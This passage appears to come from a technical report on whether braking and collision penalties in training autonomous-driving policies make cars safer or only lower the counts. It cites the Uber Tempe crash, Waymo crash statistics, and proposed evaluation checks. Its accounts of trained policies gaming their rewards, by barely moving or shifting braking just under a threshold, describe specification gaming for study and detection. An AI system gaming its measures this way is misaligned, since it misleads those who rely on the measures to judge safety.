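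RAIL's collisions fell along with its hard braking, so its policies evidently did not make this trade often enough to cancel the benefit. It is unclear from this result how much the braking penalty contributed, because the researchers introduced all three penalties together.

### Two policies that rarely braked hard

In the 2020 highway experiments by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, two policies braked hard less often than the recorded drivers, although neither was penalised for hard braking.

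One was the static Gaussian, the baseline that drove straight ahead whatever the traffic was doing. It never braked hard, and it collided often.

The other was a GAIL policy with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. It rarely braked hard, and it resembled the human drivers less closely on hard braking than on the other events. Apart from the rule-based driver, the GAIL policies had the lowest collision rates, far below those of the baseline.

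Both policies therefore look good on hard braking, but only one avoided other cars well. Even for that policy, the experiment does not show whether it needed to brake hard less often or sometimes failed to brake hard when it should have.

### The braking rule before the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the vehicle's automated driving system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. The system then held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could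 take over.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. If the danger remained after the delay and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to apply maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

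Uber's engineers wrote this rule; it was not a penalty learned in training. It still shows what can happen when a design avoids unnecessary hard braking by also holding back some that is necessary.

The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It predicted only 1.2 seconds before impact that she would be in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her. Action suppression then delayed its response by one second. The operator, who had been looking down at a television programme on her phone, began steering 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

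The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the braking rule affected the impact. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, if the brakes could have reached that level at once. Under the system's own jerk limit, which restricts how quickly braking can build up, the impact speed would have been about 50 km/h. Both the delay and the jerk limit therefore contributed to the impact speed.

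Recognising the pedestrian earlier would have helped more. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its later software would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 m/s. A deceleration of 20²/(2 × 74), or 2.7 m/s², would have stopped it in that distance without counting as a hard brake under the −3 m/s² threshold.

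Uber also changed the emergency rule after the crash, so that the system would apply the maximum allowed braking even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision. Earlier recognition should lower the number of hard brakes, while the new emergency rule should raise it. Both changes make the car safer, so anyone judging safety by the count alone would misjudge at least one of them.

### Limits built into the controls

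A designer can also rule out harsh manoeuvres completely. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, September 2026) does this by changing the actions a policy can choose from. The policy controlled all the moving vehicles in PufferDrive, a simulator that uses recorded Waymo scenes. The reward covered simple events such as collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal.

In the standard version, the policy chooses from 91 fixed combinations of acceleration and steering rate, and it can switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. In the new version, the program works out at every timestep which combinations would keep the car's lengthways and sideways acceleration and jerk within set limits, then spreads the 91 choices over that range. Of the two sets of limits used, the "aggressive" set comes from the extremes of observed human driving, and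 the tighter "normal" set comes from what seated passengers find comfortable.

| | No limits | Aggressive limits | Normal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.74% | 96.89% | 92.73% |
| Collided | 0.48% | 1.65% | 2.27% |
| Left the road | 0.25% | 0.71% | 1.15% |

The limits almost eliminated harsh motion but more than tripled the collision rate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that this is not a loss of real safety, because the low collision rate without limits reflects how much the simulator permits rather than how well the policy drives. Without limits, the policies exceeded even the aggressive set of limits on more than a quarter of their timesteps, and they avoided collisions by last-second swerves and stops that no passenger would accept.

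That is a good reason to distrust the 0.48 per cent figure, but it does not explain the difference between the two sets of limits. Both allow only motion within the range of human driving, yet collisions were 38 per cent more frequent under the tighter set. Two other ways of enforcing the limits gave increases of 26 and 34 per cent, and the results varied little between training runs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that keeping passengers comfortable restricts how well a car can react defensively. The limits covered steering as well as braking, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from gentler braking.

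A penalty is less strict than such a limit, because the policy can still brake hard when the benefit outweighs the penalty. The study did not train a version with a braking penalty, so its collision rates cannot be applied to RAIL.

The researchers also measured the motion that the car actually made, rather than the motion the policy commanded, because limits on each command do not limit their combined effect. In their vehicle model, the sideways acceleration is approximately

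v² · tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With axles 3 metres apart and the wheels turned by 3 degrees, this is about 1.7 m/s² at 10 m/s but 7 m/s² at 20 m/s. An evaluation that checked only the steering command would treat the two cases as equally gentle. The researchers also counted violations only over the timesteps a car actually drove, since a car that finished early would otherwise have had its rate diluted by time spent doing nothing.

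### Crashes on public roads

Driverless cars have now covered enough distance for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, without using a surrogate measure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) makes this comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. Operators of automated vehicles have had to report even trivial contacts, while people often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

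By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Collision Repair Mag lists reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. At the average human rate across the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so a single crash could completely change the Austin result.

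The study is a preprint submitted to a journal, but the latest peer-reviewed studies support the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

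Rear-end crashes are the most relevant to braking. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. If Waymo's cars avoided hitting the vehicle ahead by braking abruptly, one would expect them to be hit from behind more often.

The mix of crashes alone could suggest the opposite. Among human drivers, there is about one striking car for every struck one. For Waymo, the two reductions imply a ratio of 0.09 to 0.60, or about 0.15, so its cars are usually the ones hit. Jang found a similar ratio of 0.121 across several operators, counting only the more serious rear-end crashes. He warns that abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing more cars to be struck. He found no sign of this, because the automated cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones, but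 a car can also be hit while it is still slowing down. The lower rate of being rear-ended is stronger evidence against this effect, at least for Waymo.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of a braking penalty. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, software, routes and speeds, and the crash reports do not record which penalties the company used in training. Researchers can rule out some explanations. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes an insurance comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent less frequent than for the newest ones. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but other differences between the two groups could still explain it.

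To isolate the penalty's effect, a company would have to run two versions of its software, identical except for the penalty, on the same roads at the same time. Suppose one version crashed 1.28 times per million miles and the other 20 per cent less often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need to drive each version about 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 200 million miles in total by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

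## How can one tell safer driving from a lower count?

Isolating the effect of one braking penalty on public roads would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. In simulation, a team can train the same policy with and without the penalty and compare the results. It can also learn a lot from rollouts it already has. Several such checks have been used in published work, and others follow from how penalties work.

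### Disclosing how the team used each measure

A reader first needs to know which measures the developers could have influenced. They can show this by giving each measure one or more of four labels:

- **Trained on:** it appears in the reward, in the imitation objective or in a rule that ends the run.
- **Used for selection:** the team chose among policies or settings by it.
- **Monitored:** the team looked at it during development but had no rule for acting on it.
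- **Untouched:** the team first calculated it after fixing the final policy.

The table below distinguishes safer driving from a lower count for an invented policy trained by behavioural cloning with two penalties. The team trained 12 versions and kept one.

| Measure | Label | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Trained on, used for selection | Subtracted one point per step and kept the version with the fewest |
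| Hard braking | Trained on | Subtracted half a point per step at −3 m/s² or below |
| Leaving the road | Trained on | Ended the run, with no penalty term |
| Distance from the human's path | Trained on | Trained the policy to repeat recorded actions |
| Route completion | Used for selection | Rejected versions that completed under 90 per cent of routes |
| Lane changes | Monitored | Plotted them every week |
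| Hard braking by the car behind | Untouched | Counted it once, at the end |

Only the last measure is certainly held out. Lane changes may not be, because a team that notices an odd weekly plot may stop the run and change something.

The proposed table prevents readers from mistaking a trained measure for independent evidence. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked for something similar in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, advising researchers to publish the full reward function, the conditions that end a run, the discount factor and the length of a timestep. Only one of the ten driving papers they examined most closely had described all four thoroughly. Developers also have to spell out what counts as each event because, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no existing safety standard defines safety in a form that a reward function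 could use.

The table also shows whether a study reports anything it did not optimise. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveys 74 papers that measure an additional requirement such as fairness or robustness, mostly in language, vision and tabular data. It defines specification overfitting as improving such a measure while doing worse on the main task or on other requirements. Sixty-two of the papers tried to improve the measure, and 16 of those included no analysis that could reveal this kind of overfitting. Fifty-nine of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use the measure.

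### Leaving out one penalty at a time

Suppose a team penalises collisions, hard braking and leaving the road, and all three counts fall. The policy may have become more careful in general, or it may have learned three separate ways of avoiding penalties. To find out, the team can train a policy with two of the penalties, measure the third behaviour, and repeat this with each of the other pairs. It also needs a policy trained with no penalties and one trained with all three for comparison.

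The results below are invented and show events per 1,000 kilometres. With all three penalties, each training method produces 4 collisions, 90 hard brakes and 5 departures from the road, so the two methods would look the same in an ordinary evaluation.

| Penalties used | Behaviour left out | No penalties | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, off-road | Collisions | 10 | 7 | 14 |
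| Collisions, off-road | Hard brakes | 200 | 130 | 240 |
| Collisions, hard braking | Off-road events | 20 | 13 | 20 |

Method A reduces each behaviour even when training does not penalise it, which suggests that driving has improved generally. With Method B, however, collisions rise when training penalises only the other two behaviours, perhaps because the car brakes too gently in emergencies. The rise in hard braking is less worrying, since some of it may be necessary.

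Some of Method A's gain could still simply follow from fewer road departures, since a car that leaves the road may hit something there. The team should therefore repeat the comparison on scenes where neither version triggered a penalised event. The test also evaluates the training method rather than one finished policy, because each row comes from a separately trained network.

This rotation needs five training configurations. Testing every on-off combination of three penalties takes eight (2³). The three extra configurations use one penalty each and show whether the penalties interact. For instance, the braking penalty might raise collisions when used alone but not alongside a collision penalty. With all eight, the team can estimate the effect of the braking penalty from four pairs of configurations that differ only in that penalty.

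The full rotation is a proposal, but published experiments cover parts of it. *MindDrive* (2025) started from an imitation policy and added penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs, one after another, which covers five of the 16 possible combinations. With only the collision penalty, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 49.3 to 50.7 per cent, while success at merging fell from 30.3 to 28.0 per cent. The fall is small, fewer than five routes on a benchmark of 220. The starting policy had been trained without reinforcement learning, so the first step added a reward for reaching the destination as well as the collision penalty. A cleaner comparison would keep that reward in every version.

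*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the collision penalty from three driving methods and retrained them. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist then neither reduced the reward nor ended the run. At the end of training, 27.3 per cent of recent runs with the study's own method included such a collision, compared with 32.7 and 33.7 per cent for the other two. But that method's reward still came partly from a vision-language model that described dangers such as a pedestrian crossing ahead, so training still influenced collisions with pedestrians even without a penalty for them.

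### Varying the size of the penalty

A good result at one penalty weight could be luck, or it could depend on how that particular weight compares with the other rewards. A sweep repeats the training with several weights. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. If we ignore discounting, a car that hits something once and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, while a parked car scores zero. With a collision penalty of 2, the first car would score −1. A sweep of the collision penalty from 0 to 5 would show how the driving changes as the penalty grows larger than the reward for reaching the goal.

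If untouched measures improve along with the collision count over a wide range of weights, the improvement is probably general. If collisions keep falling while the untouched measures start to get worse, the larger penalty is lowering the count but making something else worse. The change may be abrupt, as it was when Pan and colleagues enlarged their networks, so intermediate weights are worth adding wherever two neighbouring results differ sharply.

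The amount of training can matter as much as the weight. In *MindDrive*, two passes of reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 55.1 per cent, but further passes lowered it to 45.1 per cent.

Researchers already search for the best penalty weight, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did for RAIL. Publishing the results for every weight they tried would make that search a useful check.

### Looking on both sides of the threshold

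A full distribution can show whether a policy has merely moved its behaviour to just below a threshold, which a count cannot show. The table compares Policy A, the earlier example in which hard braking fell from 20 events to 2, with Policy B, which has the same count.

| Strongest deceleration in each braking event | Before the penalty | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m/s² | 40 | 58 | 25 |
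| 3 to 4 m/s² | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Over 4 m/s² | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Policy A has moved 18 events below the threshold and left the most violent ones unchanged, while Policy B brakes more gently overall. Policy B could still be dangerous if it fails to brake in emergencies, so the team should also plot the distance and closing speed at which braking begins. The corresponding plot for collisions shows the smallest gap to another road user in each scene, and the one for road departures shows the distance to the road edge.

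When a penalty rises gradually from −2 m/s², events may also bunch near that point, so the plot should extend well beyond both ends of the range. These plots can be made from the stored rollouts without new training. The method follows from the problem with thresholds, although researchers do publish related distributions, such as those of speed and crash severity.

### Counting by distance driven

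A policy can also lower its collision count by hardly moving. *DriveVLM-RL* describes a policy whose reward was −1 for a collision and zero otherwise. It collided in 8.3 per cent of training runs and drove an average of 14 metres per run, while the study's own method collided in 19.0 per cent and averaged 1,347 metres. In later tests, another policy had no collisions and travelled 3.6 metres on average.

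Dividing collisions by distance corrects for this, but the result depends on how the rate is calculated. The study reports 131 collisions per kilometre for the collision-only policy and 1.61 for its own method. Because a run ended at the first collision, dividing the average collision rate by the average distance should give similar figures, but it gives 5.9 and 0.14. The collision-only policy is far worse by either calculation, but the ranking of a third policy, Revolve-auto, changes. Revolve-auto collided in 93 per cent of runs, yet the published figures give it half as many collisions per kilometre as the study's method (0.81 against 1.61), while dividing the averages gives it about five times as many.

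One possible explanation is that the study averaged the collision rates of individual runs. A car that crashed after one metre would then contribute 1,000 collisions per kilometre. Dividing total collisions by total distance would avoid this distortion, and publishing both totals would let readers check the result.

Rates per distance are also common outside research. Knox and colleagues note that California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance a car drives between times when its automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Critics object that the figure does not reflect how difficult the driving was or how serious the outcome would have been. The same objections apply in simulation, where a kilometre of empty road offers few chances to crash. Rates per junction or per merge would help account for difficulty.

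### Testing with a planner that cannot see traffic

A car can avoid many collisions by slowing down wherever traffic is usually heavy, without reacting to any particular vehicle. Researchers can test how well this works on a given benchmark with a blind probe, a planner that receives no information about the current traffic. They have used such planners for several years. On nuScenes, an older driving benchmark, planners without cameras scored well using little more than the car's own motion and a navigation command.

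In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) built a stronger probe from DrivoR, a camera-based planner. They replaced its current images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. These features contain the road layout and some indication of how crowded the place tends to be, but not which vehicles are there now. The planner still receives the car's own speed and a navigation command.

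| Score | Cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine safety tests | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, even the collision score hardly changed, from 99.0 with cameras to 98.3 with memories only. The test lasts four seconds, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the recorded driver was already braking. The planner also drove more cautiously, so most of the drop in its score came from making less progress along the route. Bench2Drive is harder to pass from memories alone because its routes are longer and start from a standstill. In the RealEngine safety tests, the simulator inserts vehicles that the planner could not predict from any memory.

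A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts to other road users. The probe tests what the benchmark requires rather than what the planner can do, so it does not show that DrivoR ignores other road users. Blind policies can also reveal a broken simulator, as they did in the NAVSIM audit by Wei and colleagues.

The blind probe's collision rate is a useful reference for a penalised policy. If training lowers the policy's collision rate from 6 to 3 per cent, and a blind planner that covers the same distance also reaches 3 per cent, caution alone could explain the gain. A test with inserted vehicles would then be more informative.

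### Was the reward wrong, or did training fail?

When a trained car drives badly, the reward may have favoured bad driving, or training may have failed to find the good driving that the reward favoured. Comparing the total reward, also called the return, of different drives helps to tell which happened. Suppose a policy cuts corners and earns 80 points. If a careful drive on the same route would earn 95, training failed to find it, but if it would earn 70, the reward favoured cutting corners.

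Knox and colleagues found that readers often could not make this comparison. Eight of the ten papers they examined closely used shaped rewards, which add hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane centre, to the outcomes the designer wants. Only three of the eight reported return. The other five judged their policies by different measures, which left it unclear whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor optimisation. Knox and colleagues recommended defining the true reward separately from the hints and reporting both totals. Their review covers work up to 2021.

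Knox and colleagues also tested reward functions without training a policy. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score. All nine scored driving above staying parked even at the crash rate estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

Two later studies develop these ideas. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how closely a reward's ranking of example runs agrees with a person's. Without ties, their coefficient is

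(agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

so agreement on four pairs out of five gives 0.6. In a study of 11 practitioners using a small test problem, access to the coefficient raised the success rate in choosing rewards that produced good policies by 41 per cent. It can identify a reward that ranks drives wrongly before anyone trains on it, provided that the examples include the relevant mistakes.

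*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports two kinds of failure separately for robot hands. Of the rewards written by an automated system called Eureka, 21.2 per cent gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4 per cent led to high reward while the robot failed its task. Driving studies could also report these two rates separately.

Even a benchmark's own reward can be flawed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined 67 learned policies for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of the policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but two of the study's authors rated the movements and judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the flaw was in the reward.

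### What the checks cost

The disclosure table, distributions and distance rates take almost no extra work. A blind probe can also take fairly little, since Löwens and colleagues needed only five more rounds of training for NAVSIM. Training with different penalties takes much more. Eight configurations with three random seeds each require 24 training runs, and testing every combination of five weights for each of three penalties would require 375 runs with the same number of seeds. Varying one weight at a time around the chosen setting requires only 12 new configurations, or 36 runs, but it can miss interactions between penalties.

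Smaller networks would take less compute, but given the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found, a penalty that works well for a small network may fail for a large one. If a team can train only one extra configuration, it should remove the penalty whose benefit it wants to claim and keep everything else the same. For a braking penalty, three seeds trained without it would provide better evidence of its effect than many results from policies that all used it.

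### How held-out measures wear out

A held-out measure loses its value if developers keep choosing policies by it. Suppose a team counts how often its car makes the driver behind brake hard, and keeps the best of 20 versions. Each version's score depends partly on how considerate its driving is overall and partly on habits that affect only this measure, such as avoiding lanes with cars close behind. If the two parts are independent, normally distributed and vary equally, on average half of the winner's lead will come from the narrow habits. Testing on new scenes will not remove that half, because the habits are part of the policy. If the team builds its next 20 versions from the winner and selects by the same measure again, the narrow habits can accumulate.

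The same thing happens when developers adjust a reward after watching the results. In the review by Knox and colleagues, all eight papers that described their design process reported tuning the reward by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues later observed expert practitioners at work and found evidence that this process overfits reward functions (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023).

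*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simple test for such wear. Its researchers compared a new method with earlier ones on 21 tasks, seven of which they had used at some point during development. The ranking held when they left those seven out. A driving team could likewise leave out every measure that had influenced a decision and check whether the new policy still came out ahead.

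The team could reserve a few measures for that comparison by asking someone outside the team to choose them and keep them secret until the policy is final. If the team then uses the results to plan the next version, the next disclosure table should list those measures under "used for selection", even if the reward stays the same.
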